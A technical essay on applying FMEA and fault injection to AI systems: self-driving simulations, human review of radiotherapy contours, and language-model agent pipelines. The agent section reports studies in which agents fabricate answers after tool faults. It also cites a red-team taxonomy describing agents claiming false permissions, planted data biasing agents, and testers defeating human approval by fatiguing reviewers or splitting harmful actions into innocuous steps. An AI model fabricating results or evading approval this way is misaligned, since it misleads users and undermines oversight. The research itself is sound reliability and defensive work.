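| Orientation | 5 completed | 5 completed |
| Satellite positioning | 5 completed | 5 completed |

Losing the lidar completely was worse than receiving bad data from it. With no data, the van drove on until it hit something, whereas with severe noise it stopped. For the gyroscope, noisy data was worse than none. The software ignored missing gyroscope data and corrected the van's heading by matching lidar scans to a map, but noisy data pushed the heading off course between corrections. An analyst filling in a table by judgement would probably have rated "no output" at least as severe as "noisy output" for both sensors.

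Autoware's perception software includes health checks that can report degraded perception so that the vehicle slows down or stops. An analyst could reasonably have entered these checks in the table as a compensating provision, but they did not prevent any of the five lidar collisions in the simulation. Safety mechanisms like these do not operate in normal driving, which is one reason ISO 26262 recommends fault injection, as Juez Uriagereka, Lattarulo and colleagues explain in *Fault Injection method for Safety and Controllability Evaluation of Automated Driving*.

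One run per fault was not enough, because the noise is random. The researchers repeated the severe gyroscope noise five times at each place and got 14 collisions, 6 stops and 5 lane departures. When the fault began at the right turn, the van stopped in the original run but crashed in three of the five repeats, so a severity score based on the original run would have been too low.

The results also apply only to the simulated design. Losing satellite positioning hardly affected Autoware because it located the van mainly by lidar. Juez Uriagereka and colleagues simulated a small city car that steered by satellite positioning, and tried faults of different lengths until the car strayed more than 0.655 metres from the centre of its lane or its steering reached its limit. The car could tolerate a permanent positioning failure for only 177 milliseconds. The row "no satellite position" would therefore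 need quite different severity scores for the two vehicles.

The camera did not work with the researchers' version of Autoware, so they left it out and ignored traffic lights. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about camera-based networks. Each run also kept the single-failure assumption by injecting only one fault, and 35 of the 50 runs ended well partly because the lidar compensated. The ten faults form 40 pairs in which the two faults affect different measurements, so testing each of these pairs at the five places would have taken only 200 more runs.

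### From a flipped bit to the car's path

Hardware faults are far more numerous than sensor faults. To deal with them, Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026) developed a two-step method in *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*. They tested it on a network that finds lane markings for two driving aids, one that keeps the car centred in its lane and one that steers it back when it drifts towards the edge.

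1. **Still images:** They flipped the most significant bit of each of the network's 7,940,846 weights, one at a time. For each flip, they ran the network on three images per scenario and measured how far its estimate of the lane's centre moved.
2. **Simulated driving:** They took the 1,000 flips with the largest effects in each scenario and simulated 23 seconds of driving with each one. The simulation included the controller and the motion of the car.

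The nine scenarios were a straight road, a winding road and a road where another vehicle cuts in, each by day, at night and in rain.

On the still images, the lane centre moved by up to 4 centimetres on the straight road and by up to 1.3 metres when another vehicle cut in. Flips in 19 consecutive layers had no effect, partly because some of those layers mainly serve other tasks, such as detecting objects. An analyst could leave those layers out when analysing lane keeping, but a flip in one of them might still cause the braking function to miss a pedestrian.

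In the simulated driving, the controller compensated for most of the errors. Two faults by day, three at night and nine in rain made the car with lane centring leave its lane. Hegde and colleagues report this as 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of the faults they simulated in this step. The simulated faults were the worst from the first step, so the share among all eight million is much smaller. At night with a vehicle cutting in, 66 per cent of the faults disturbed the car's sideways acceleration beyond the researchers' limit, but very few took it out of its lane.

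The ranking of faults also changed in simulated driving. Faults in the early layers often caused large errors on still images, but the controller mostly corrected for them while driving, and faults in the output layers caused the worst behaviour. Engineers relying on an FMEA that ended with the "local effect" column would therefore have protected the early layers rather than the output layers.

The method never simulates flips that look harmless on three still images, so it could miss a small but constant error that, for example, pushes the car slowly sideways. To check, the researchers simulated 200 flips in daytime from each of three groups, those with large, small and no effect on the images. Flips with small effects behaved almost the same as flips with none, while those with large effects produced far bigger swings of the steering wheel.

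They also ran ten faults on the kind of embedded computer a car might carry, with the road still simulated, and saw the same number of lane departures as in the pure simulation. This is reassuring, but ten faults is a small sample. The lane-centring tests also ran at only 12 km/h, and the researchers expect more failures at higher speeds.

Simulating a drive for every flip in every scenario would have taken one processor core between 264,000 and 288,000 hours, or at least 30 years. The two steps together took about 6,650 hours, roughly a fortieth as long, and nearly all of that was spent on the still images. But this covers only one bit per weight. If each weight has 32 bits, as is common, flipping each of them would increase the time for the first step alone to more than 200,000 hours.

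### Sampling and searching

The number of runs is a product of everything the engineer varies:

$$\text{runs} = \text{signals} \times \text{behaviours} \times \text{sizes} \times \text{start times} \times \text{durations} \times \text{situations}$$

The braking function has four information connections. Testing each with the tool's eight fault behaviours, three sizes of each behaviour, ten start times, five durations and ten driving situations would take 48,000 runs for single faults alone. One computer would need about a month to finish them at the speed of MoSAFE's simulations.

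Lee and colleagues built a tool that writes such lists automatically by applying eight guidewords, such as "loss of function" and "late", to every variable in a Simulink model. For "less than requested", it might try 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the correct value. Each fault has a start time and a duration. The full list is usually too long to run, so the engineer chooses a level of statistical confidence and the tool calculates how many faults to inject.

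The usual formula for this kind of sample, at 95 per cent confidence, is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

where $p$ is the share of faults that cause a failure and $e$ is the acceptable margin of error. For a margin of one percentage point, $n$ is at most 9,604, whether the full list has ten million entries or ten billion. Random sampling is therefore a cheap way to estimate how many faults are dangerous.

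Random fault injection is a poor way to find rare dangerous faults. If one fault in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 1,692 has only a 16 per cent chance of containing any. Hegde and colleagues used that sample size to compare random injection with their own method, which left out the layers that had shown no effect. Their method took 33 hours instead of 56 and found up to 14 per cent more large steering deviations.

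Sampling also cannot supply the occurrence score, although Lee and colleagues suggest that it can. The share of injected faults that lead to a failure corresponds to $\beta$ in the military criticality formula, the probability that a failure mode has the stated effect. How often the fault arises has to be estimated from another source.

Engineers can find rare dangerous faults by using the results so far to choose the next run. The best-known example is DriveFI, which researchers at NVIDIA introduced in 2019. It uses Bayesian methods, which update an estimate as evidence arrives, to pick the faults and driving scenes most likely to end in an accident. *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation* recounts that DriveFI found hundreds of safety-critical faults within hours in two industrial driving systems, NVIDIA's own and Baidu's Apollo, where weeks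 of random injection had found few or none. Because such a search selects dangerous faults and scenes, its crash rate does not indicate how common dangerous faults are. An analyst could use a search to find rows for the table and a random sample to estimate $\beta$.

Later work has mostly expanded what engineers can test and made testing easier. CarFASE (2023) connects CARLA to openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and can simulate attacks as well as accidental faults. In one test, making the camera image brighter worsened openpilot's lane keeping. Su and colleagues choose faults by searching a model of the car's architecture for parameters whose failure could affect the function under test. *FaultGene* (2026) uses a language model to help generate tests for a rig with real computing hardware. The rig can delay or misalign sensor data and flip bits in its processors' registers.

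Automation also helps after a design change, when an old table may no longer be correct. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes a racing-car project that connects its simulations, including injected delays and malfunctions, to the system through which its engineers submit code. The tests then run and produce a report automatically. The paper also notes that several published test reports for self-driving vehicles, including Waymo's, mainly describe driving without faults.

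### Checking a fault tree

Simulation can also test the reasoning behind a table. *Verification of Component Fault Trees using Error Effect Simulations* (Reiter, Zeller and colleagues, 2021) reduces a fault tree to its minimal cut sets. For each cut set, a program injects the listed faults and monitors the output for the predicted failure. Any one of the faults joined by an OR should produce the failure, while faults joined by an AND should produce it only when all of them are present.

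The braking function has five minimal cut sets for a collision, one single failure and four pairs. Checking them would take ten simulation runs. Six would inject one failure each, to confirm that only the sideways error causes a collision alone, and four would inject the pairs. An eleventh run, with a dead radar and weak brakes, would show that the HiP-HOPS rules were wrong to list this pair, and the engineers could then correct the rule.

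Reiter and colleagues tried the method on an assistant that reads speed limit signs and advises the driver of an electric car when to coast or brake. The fault tree predicted that corrupted pixels in the camera image would lead to a wrong speed limit. They simulated a horizontal band of dead pixels, which hid the sign while it was far away. The classifier gave no answer at that distance, rather than a wrong one, and read the sign correctly once the car was closer. The speed limit arrived after 29.1 seconds instead of 28.8.

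The safety engineers had overlooked this late output, so they added it to the tree. They also kept the wrong speed limit in the tree, although the simulation had not produced one, because a rare misreading might take a very large number of runs to appear. A simulation is therefore more useful for adding effects to a table than for removing them.

The engineers can look for missing connections by monitoring every output during every run, including outputs that the tree does not link to the injected fault. The extra monitors add little work, because they can all use the same run. The number of faults and combinations to inject still grows with the system.

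### Simulator realism and missing faults

The simulated faults are often simpler than real ones. In the Autoware runs, severe noise was random and centred on the true value, whereas rain, fog or snow causes stray points and missing returns in lidar data. Hegde and colleagues add that simulators such as CARLA often oversimplify the car's motion and support too few types of sensor. The Autoware study therefore presents its results as a comparison between sensors, not as a prediction of what would happen on the road.

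A simulator includes some interactions that nobody has to list. If it models the car's suspension, hard braking tips the camera forward and changes what the detector receives, without anyone writing a rule for that connection. HiP-HOPS follows a loop like this, from braking to the detector and back, only once. Most of the e-bike's unexpected oscillations came from a similar loop between the controller and the motor.

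The mismatch between the detector's and the planner's confidence thresholds is harder to catch, because there is no fault to inject. A simulated drive would expose it only if the detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence between the two thresholds. The car would then hit the pedestrian even in the golden run. Comparing the golden run with the faulty runs would show no difference, so engineers also have to check the golden run against a requirement, such as "stops before the pedestrian".

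Reiter and colleagues say that even a very large number of runs cannot guarantee that engineers have injected every relevant fault, and that injection cannot replace an FMEA or a fault tree. Juez Uriagereka and colleagues say that an FMEA, in turn, needs injection tests to verify or complete it. A few successful runs are also weak evidence that a system tolerates the fault injected. The Autoware van completed all five runs without satellite positioning. If the five places were a random sample of the town's streets, that result would still be compatible with the fault causing a failure in up to 45 per cent of them.

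## How does an FMEA include the people who act on a model's output?

Simulation can show what a car does when its radar fails, but not whether the driver notices the warning lamp. The first table for the braking function listed an alerted driver as a safeguard against radar failure but had no row for a driver who ignores the alert. A use-related FMEA adds such rows, each covering a step a person takes and an error they could make during it. Medical device makers have a particular reason to use this method because regulators ask them for something very similar.

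### From tasks to use errors

In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a use error as something a user does, or fails to do, that the manufacturer did not expect and that leads to a result the user did not expect. The result must not come solely from a device failure, and it must cause harm or be able to. The definition excludes sabotage and reckless use.

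The analyst first breaks the use of the device into tasks. FDA divides a blood glucose test into seven, from placing the test strip in the meter to deciding what to do about the reading. For each task, the analyst asks how the user might fail to perceive the information, misjudge what it means, or act wrongly on it, then works out what harm could follow and what design change could prevent it. FDA recommends doing this as a team that includes a clinician or patient who knows the device, a design engineer and a human factors specialist.

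In radiotherapy, for example, someone outlines the tumour and the nearby organs on each slice of a CT scan before treatment, so that planning software can aim radiation at the tumour and spare the organs. A learned model can now draw the outlines, and a clinician reviews them. The four rows below illustrate an FMEA of that review.

| Task | Kind of error | Use error | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look through every slice | Perception | Skips the last slices, where the organ tapers off | Software accepts approval only after the reviewer has opened every slice |
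| Compare the outline with the organ | Judgement | Accepts the model's edge on a blurred scan | Reviewer outlines one slice before seeing the model's version |
| Correct the outline | Action | Corrects one slice and forgets its neighbours | Software warns of sudden jumps between slices |
| Approve the outline | Action | Approves the version from before the corrections | Only the latest version has an approval button |

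Any of the four errors can make the planning software treat part of an organ as ordinary tissue, so it may send too much radiation through that part.

All four controls change the software. CENELEC's *Medical devices* (2020), the European text of an amendment to the usability standard IEC 62366-1, requires manufacturers to consider a safer design first, then protective measures such as warnings, and last written safety information and training. The FDA also puts design ahead of training and labels, because people forget their training and may not have the label with them.

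### What regulators ask for

FDA calls its version of the table a use-related risk analysis. It finalised its current guidance, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), on 29 May 2026 and has applied it since 1 August. Slides by Fiala and Maiorana (2026), of FDA's human factors team, list the table's columns: the task, the possible use error, the hazardous situation, the harm, its severity, whether the task is critical, the controls, and the test of whether each control works.

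This is close to an FMEA, but it has no occurrence or detection scores and therefore no risk priority number. FDA describes it as drawing on FMEA, known problems with similar devices and early trials with users, and expects manufacturers to update it as the design changes. The connection was not always clear to industry. A column in Pharmaceutical Online (2024) raised the questions of whether the analysis in earlier FDA guidance was an FMEA or a hazard analysis, and how probability estimates were supposed to feed into it.

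The international standard IEC 62366-1, *Medical devices* (2020), sets out a longer process. The manufacturer describes who will use the device and where, then identifies possible use errors, hazards and the scenarios in which the errors lead to the hazards. A use-related FMEA can cover most of this analysis. The manufacturer then tests the design with users during development and again at the end. If the manufacturer follows this process, the standard treats the device as acceptably safe to use unless objective evidence, such as reports made after it goes on sale, shows otherwise.

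FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices is less settled. The agency published a draft in January 2025, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it aims to finalise the guidance during the fiscal year that began in October 2026. In August 2026, FDA issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and reissued its 2016 human factors guidance, to which it had planned only minor changes.

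In the 2025 draft, FDA points out that users may be unable to check a deep neural network's recommendation, even if they know all the network's inputs and weights. It expects more errors when users have little training in interpreting models, when they must act urgently, and when updates change the model. It also warns that displays meant to explain a model's output can mislead people. Where a person makes the final decision, it suggests testing the person and the model together, for example in a reader study, which compares how well clinicians read images with and without the device.

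### Why severity comes before probability

ISO 14971, the general standard for medical device risk, defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. For use errors, however, FDA considers severity the better guide, because the probability is very hard to estimate and many errors are discovered only when people use the device. FDA therefore defines a critical task by severity alone, as one that could cause serious harm, including compromised medical care, if done wrongly or not at all.

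If 15 people try a device and nobody makes a particular error, the true error rate could still be as high as 18 per cent. Few manufacturers could test enough people to show that an error is rare, so a team that scored an error 2 out of 10 for occurrence would mostly be guessing. Ranking by severity prevents such a guess from pushing a fatal error down the list.

Severity does not distinguish between the four errors in the radiotherapy table, since all of them could overdose the same organ. The team cannot use it to decide which error to fix first, or to judge whether the review catches enough of the model's mistakes.

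### A missed part of an organ

Suppose the model leaves out part of an organ in 2 per cent of patients, and the reviewer overlooks 30 per cent of those omissions. An ordinary FMEA would record the model's error and the reviewer's error in separate rows.

| Column | Row for the model | Row for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Leaves out part of an organ | Does not notice that part of an organ is missing |
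| Everything else works, so | The reviewer notices and corrects the outline | The model's outline is complete |
| End effect | A few minutes of extra work | None |
| Conclusion | Controlled | Controlled |

Each row is correct under the single-failure assumption, but together the two failures let an incomplete outline through to treatment in

$$0.02 \times 0.30 = 0.006$$

or 0.6 per cent of patients. A hospital that treats 2,000 patients a year would have 40 incomplete outlines, of which the reviewers would correct 28 and miss 12. A double-failure matrix would show this pair in one of its cells.

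The military procedure's exception for safety devices would also apply here, because the reviewer acts as a safety device. FDA's analysis gives the same result, because it rates the reviewer's error by the harm that error could cause. An analyst who follows either approach will mark the review as critical, but still needs the 30 per cent figure to know how well the review protects patients.

### How much do reviewers catch?

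Radiotherapy teams have applied FMEA to automated planning for several years. The review *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (2023) reports that Kisling and colleagues scored the risks of one such system twice, first with the usual manual checks of each plan and then with automated checks added. The automated checks lowered the highest and the average risk score. Nealon and colleagues (2022) used an FMEA of automated planning to find risks, then reduced them by changing the software's interface, the checking procedure and the training.

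Both exercises scored risk by judgement. The 2019 paper on the first, *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, notes that an FMEA reflects the experience and bias of the team that performs it. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues later planted errors at each point where a person takes part in the process, to see whether people would catch them. After the researchers fixed several weak points, people caught most errors at the key steps but none when uploading and approving the outlines. The staff doing that step had no training in checking outlines, so an FMEA that listed "approval" as a safeguard would have underestimated the risk.

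The most detailed figures come from the Radiation Planning Assistant, a system built at the MD Anderson Cancer Center for clinics with few staff. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2026) cites an estimate that only 37 per cent of patients in low- and middle-income countries have access to the radiotherapy they need. The system draws the outlines and produces the treatment plan, but a person still enters the dose and the margin, a border around the target that allows for movement and imprecise positioning.

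For *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors in fully automated radiotherapy plans?*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) had the system plan treatment for 20 prostate patients and deliberately entered wrong values for five of them. Two plans had a dose of 66 gray instead of 60. Four, including one of those two, had a margin of 3 millimetres instead of the usual 4 at the back and 6 elsewhere. Five medical physicists then reviewed all the plans without knowing what the study was about.

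Four of the five physicists caught the wrong dose in the first ten patients and three caught it in the second ten. Court and colleagues give the overall detection rate as 80 per cent, but these counts come to about 70 per cent. No physicist questioned a correct dose.

The physicists did much worse on the margins. Two never commented on them and missed all four errors. The other three caught all four, but also wrongly flagged 14, 11 and 6 of the 16 plans with correct margins. If one plan in 100 had a wrong margin, only about one in 65 of these three physicists' flags would be justified, and colleagues would probably start to ignore their objections.

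The margin error is also hard to see, because the usual dose check uses the target defined by the margins the user entered. The median plan delivered 59.0 gray to 98 per cent of that prostate target, above the required 57, but only 56.2 gray when measured against the correct margins, which fails the requirement.

The researchers tried putting "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" in the names of the targets and adding a reference outline with a 5-millimetre border. Neither remedy helped the physicists tell wrong margins from correct ones. Different planning programs draw the same margin slightly differently, so reviewers who redrew it saw errors that were not there.

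The five physicists overlooked 40 per cent of the margin errors on average, because two of them missed every error and the other three missed none. In a clinic whose only physicist does not check margins, every such error would get past review. An analyst should therefore split this row into reviewers who routinely check margins and reviewers who do not, much as the detector's rows needed splitting by day and night.

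The study was small, with five physicists from one hospital and five patients with faulty plans. The reviewers also knew they were part of a research project, and a quarter of the plans contained errors, so they may have been more alert than usual. The study had no manually made plans for comparison, so it does not show whether automation made anyone less careful. The two physicists who ignored margins may always have done so, and Court and colleagues note that about the same share of physicists in a professional survey skip this check.

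### Why the reviewer's error rate changes

In the organ example, the share of omissions that the reviewer overlooks, 30 per cent, depends on the model, partly because the reviewer and the model may find the same scans hard. Suppose half of the model's omissions are obvious and half lie on blurred edges, and the reviewer overlooks 10 per cent of the obvious ones and 50 per cent of the others. The average is 30 per cent. If engineers eliminate all the obvious omissions, the model's error rate halves, from 2 per cent to 1. But the share of patients with an uncorrected outline falls only from 0.6 to 0.5 per cent, because the remaining omissions are the ones the reviewer overlooks more often.

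The other reason is over-reliance, also called automation bias. People check less when checking seldom finds errors. As an illustration, a reviewer who sees ten patients a week would meet an incomplete outline about every five weeks if the model errs in 2 per cent of cases, and about every 20 weeks if it errs in 0.5 per cent. Over-reliance also affects people who supervise automated cars, such as the inattentive test driver in Tempe, Arizona.

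| Situation | Model's omissions | Share the reviewer overlooks | Patients with an uncorrected outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Better model, equally careful reviewer | 0.5% | 30% | 0.15% |
| Better model, less careful reviewer | 0.5% | 80% | 0.4% |
| New scanner makes the model worse again | 2% | 80% | 1.6% |

An analyst who kept the old 30 per cent would expect the better model to prevent three quarters of the harm, but it prevents only a third. The case in the last row is more dangerous, because nearly three times as many patients have an uncorrected outline as at the start, even though the model is no worse than it was then. FDA warns in its 2025 draft that users may be less likely to notice such a decline when the process is highly automated and involves little human interaction.

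A reader study can measure over-reliance only if it reports results separately for the cases the model gets wrong. Suppose 1,000 scans each contain a lesion and the model finds 950. Working alone, radiologists find 850, including 30 of the 50 the model misses. Working with the model, they find its 950 but only 15 of the other 50, for a total of 965. The overall gain of 115 lesions is real, but reporting only that figure would hide the 15 that radiologists overlooked because they trusted the model.

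### Can the table keep up?

Critics can object that an FMEA is the wrong tool for analyzing over-reliance because its rows list fixed errors, whereas over-reliance is a response to the system. Improving the model can change how much reviewers rely on it, so a safeguard added to one row can weaken another. Reviewers may also develop habits that nobody listed, such as approving outlines in batches at the end of the day. FDA accepts that use errors often surprise analysts and that analysis on paper does not involve real users.

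The usual answer is to update the table as evidence arrives. FDA tells manufacturers to plan tests with users around the FMEA's results and to add any new errors the tests reveal. It also points them to complaint files and to its database of reported device problems. For AI-enabled devices, FDA's 2025 draft guidance also includes changes in users' behaviour among the things a manufacturer's monitoring plan should look for after the device goes on sale.

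This reply works well for new kinds of error, since one observed case is enough to add a row. It works less well for error rates, because a hospital normally sees only the omissions that its reviewers correct. Suppose the hospital with 2,000 patients made 28 corrections last year and 14 this year. The fall could mean that the model now errs half as often and the reviewers missed six incomplete outlines this year. It could also mean that the model is unchanged and the reviewers missed 26, or 65 per cent of its omissions.

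To distinguish them, the hospital could plant known errors in routine work, as Court and colleagues did in their experiment, and remove them before treatment. If it planted 100 omissions and reviewers overlooked 30, the true rate of missed omissions would probably be between 21 and 39 per cent, which is precise enough to detect a rise to 65 per cent. But planting errors makes reviewers more alert, so the measured rate would probably be too low. In the third part of Court and colleagues' study, one physicist who had never commented on margins began to flag them after the subject had come up.

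The hospital or manufacturer also needs a reason to repeat the measurement, and FDA's 2026 guidance does not treat a model update as one. In an example from Fiala and Maiorana, a manufacturer changes how well its software detects lesions in the gut but leaves the interface, users, training and labelling the same. It then has to submit only a short summary, with no new test data on how people use the device. FDA stresses that this rule covers what manufacturers submit, not how they manage risk internally. Even so, a manufacturer that followed the example could double its detector's accuracy without anyone checking whether doctors still look for the lesions it misses.

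## Can an FMEA cover a pipeline of language-model agents and tools?

An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as a database search, and reads the result before choosing the next one. In a pipeline of agents, most outputs go straight to a program or another model, and a person sees only a few of them, whereas a radiotherapy reviewer sees every outline before treatment. Many of the dangers come from what the parts pass to one another, so interface FMEA is the natural form to try first.

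### A pipeline that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses agents to pay its suppliers. A clerk writes, "Pay this month's invoices from approved suppliers, but ask me before you pay anyone more than £5,000." A language model, the planner, turns this into steps. It can search a supplier database, call a payment tool, and keep notes in a memory that lasts from one month to the next. A second language model, the checking agent, compares each invoice with the original order in the database. The clerk approves payments above the limit.

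These six elements have 30 possible connections, counting each direction separately, and 12 of them exist. The planner exchanges information with each of the other five elements, and the checking agent also exchanges information with the database. Applying the five failure modes used for the braking function's object list (missing, wrong, late, repeated and out of order) to each connection gives 60 rows. Here are five examples.

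| Connection | Failure mode | End effect | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner to payment tool | Wrong argument: a valid account number, copied from a forged invoice | Money goes to a thief | Tool accepts only a supplier's reference number and looks up the account itself |
| Database to planner | Error read as data: a search times out and returns an empty list, and the planner concludes that nobody has paid the invoice yet | Company pays twice | Every result carries a status and a row count |
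| Planner to checking agent | Summary leaves out the £5,000 limit | Checking agent passes a £7,200 invoice without flagging it | Clerk's own words travel with the summary |
| Memory to planner | Old note lists a supplier as approved after the company has dropped it | Company pays a supplier it no longer trusts | Planner looks up the supplier's status before each payment |
| Planner to clerk | Request reads "12 routine payments", but one goes to a new account | Clerk approves all 12 | A program writes the request from the payment calls |

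Similar failures occur in real agents. In one test in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported revenue of $32,000 when the true total was $48,750. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often dropped, narrowed or broadened limits such as price ceilings when they delegated a task. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives an example of stale information, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure. The model presents it as current and a technician follows it, although no single component appears to have failed.

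The single-failure assumption hides some of the danger here too. The clerk should notice a forged account number on a large payment, and a vague request does no harm if every payment in it is correct. But if both failures occur, the money is lost. The 60 rows form 1,770 possible pairs of failures.

### Catalogues of agent failures

Analysts need examples of what "wrong" might look like in a pipeline, because the five generic failure modes do not provide any. MAST, a 2025 taxonomy from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, has 14 failure modes drawn from more than 1,600 recorded runs of seven multi-agent frameworks. The modes fall into three groups: faulty system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. The researchers also built a language-model judge to label runs automatically.

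Such labels need care. Kaynar and colleagues had two language models sort 216 runs into behavioural categories of their own, such as "retry loop", and the models agreed on only 67 per cent of the runs. They agreed on 94 per cent when they only had to decide whether the agent had answered correctly, fabricated an answer or failed honestly.

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) links software bugs to system components. The researchers collected 13,602 bug reports and fixes from 40 open-source projects, read a sample of 385 and derived 34 types of fault. The types cover the agent's reasoning and control, its context and memory, its tools, and the underlying infrastructure. Developers had noticed and fixed these faults, so the sample probably contains few of the wrong values that go unnoticed because they look plausible. Of 145 practitioners surveyed, 84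 per cent said the list covered the faults they had met, but some wanted more on errors of meaning and on coordination between agents.

Microsoft's list concentrates on attacks. Its red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, based the 2025 version on interviews, threat modelling with other companies and early experience. The June 2026 revision, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, draws on 12 months of attacks on deployed systems. It adds seven failure modes, including a compromised agent that claims permissions it does not have and data planted early in a session that biases the agent's later steps. Testers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness, either by wearing people down with requests or by splitting a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless.

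Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, describe six modes for systems in which one organisation controls every agent:

- one agent's unreliable output spreads to others
- messages lose or distort information
- agents built on similar models fail together
- agents conform to one another's errors
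- an agent misjudges what another knows or wants
- agents pursue objectives that conflict

The institute relates these modes to typical arrangements of agents, and leaves each organisation to rate severity, because severity depends on how the system is used. Shekkizhar and colleagues cover the opposite case, in which agents act for different people or companies. They derived 20 failure modes from more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios.

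None of these catalogues supplies an occurrence score. Pan and colleagues point out that incident reports give a rate only if someone also counts how much the system was used. But the catalogues can help with effects. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both failed and successful runs of investigative agents. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones, while step repetition appeared in 71 and 59 per cent. If half of all runs failed, 83 per cent of runs with incorrect verification would be failures, compared with 55 per cent of runs with step repetition. Step repetition is therefore a weak predictor of failure. The figure for verification is partly circular, since approving a wrong answer is itself an incorrect verification.

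### Inside one component, at a connection, or only in a group

Sorting the modes by where they arise shows which kind of table can hold them.

| Where the failure arises | Examples |
|---|---|
| In one component | Overconfidence; a program that mishandles an exception; an agent that reveals its internal instructions |
| At a connection between two components | A parser that cannot read a model's output; an agent that ignores another's message; an orchestrator that accepts false permissions; two companies' records that disagree |
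| Only in a group | Conformity; similar models failing together; conflicting objectives; harm that every agent leaves to another |

The most common root cause in Shah and colleagues' sample, at 28 per cent, was a mismatch in data format between components. Typically, a model produced loosely structured text where a program expected a strict format. Another 22 per cent came from changes in outside software on which the agent framework depended. Both causes lie at connections, which supports using an interface FMEA for agents, although it has no obvious row for a failure that arises only in a group of agents.

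### An FMEA made for AI systems

Pan and colleagues' AI-FMEA lists 12 failure modes at four levels: technical components, the agent's working loop, its conduct, and the network of agents and their governance. For each mode, a table gives typical causes, signals that would reveal it, and controls. The table has no columns for effects, severity or occurrence, so it is closer to a checklist than to a finished FMEA.

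An analyst can turn its general rows into specific ones. The row for information loss between agents lists summarising and free-form messages as causes, missing critical facts as the signal, and structured messages with source excerpts as a control. For the invoice pipeline, the analyst would write one row for the summary leaving out the £5,000 limit, and another for each further handoff that carries a constraint. Pan and colleagues have not shown that engineers find new problems this way. Their case studies cover self-driving cars, an image classifier and perception errors, but no pipeline of language-model agents.

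They also propose measuring risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, while noting that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A short test would probably include no catastrophic failures, so the measured average would be low. The older FMEA rule of rating each failure by its worst potential consequence suits agents better in this respect.

### Injecting faults into agents

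An FMEA row is more useful if engineers can trigger its failure at will. The *Failure Modes in Agentic AI* workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference, asks researchers for small, reproducible triggers and fixes that others can verify. Fault injection provides such triggers for tool failures.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as trading and booking travel. Most trials included one injected fault in a tool call: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a wrong value in the right format. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8 per cent with a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8 per cent of trials without an injected fault, partly because the test environments produce their own errors. Instructing agents to check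 every result did not improve detection.

To measure recovery, Kraishan compared the final state of each run, such as the bookings made, with that of a fault-free run by the same model. But two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3 per cent of the time, so no single run could serve as the reference. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery below that baseline, to 39.9 per cent. Plausible wrong values could still cause harm that this measure misses. The injected error changed what the agent read but not the underlying records, so an agent could tell the user something false and still end in the right state.

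Kaynar and colleagues injected nine types of fault into the tools of four agents, for 2,100 runs in all, and graded the answers. Agents gave a correct answer in 45.6 per cent of runs, fabricated one in 17.3 per cent, and otherwise reported that they could not finish or gave no result. When a tool returned incomplete data, 38.3 per cent of runs ended in a fabricated answer. When the operating system denied permission, 15.3 per cent ended in a fabricated answer and 78.1 per cent in an honest failure. An analyst therefore cannot assume that "no output" is always worse than "partial output".

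The effects of remedies also varied with the fault. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) replayed recorded runs with 12 types of injected fault, so that developers could test a fix against the same failure. The table below compares success rates before and after a fault or a remedy.

| Study and fault | Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan, missing tool | Without and with the fault | 63.3% | 39.9% |
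| Mazumder and Lia, timeout, weakest agent | Without and with retries | As low as 30% | 100% |
| Mazumder and Lia, out-of-date data, weakest agent | Without and with remedies | 30–40% | 30–40% |
| Kaynar and colleagues, all nine faults | Without and with a monitor | 45.6% | 56.3% |

The monitor in the last row combines a stronger language model, which watches the agent after an error appears, with ordinary code that checks the final answer. Among other things, the code recalculates totals and checks whether the answer's main figures appear in the tools' outputs. The monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent. But this kind of check would probably pass the $32,000 revenue figure, which was the correct total of the rows the agent had received. A row count from the database would reveal the missing half.

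Fault type explained 1.6 times as much of the variation in fabrication as model choice did, which supports organising a table by fault. But the two together explained only about a tenth of the variation. The rest came from other sources, such as chance and differences between tasks.

The single-failure assumption is also harder to defend for long tasks. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies a fault rate to each step, so longer tasks have more faults. If each step has a 10 per cent chance of a fault, independently of the others, 65 per cent of ten-step tasks have at least one fault and 26 per cent have two or more. Kraishan's trials injected at most one fault each, so they provide no evidence about the effects of multiple faults.

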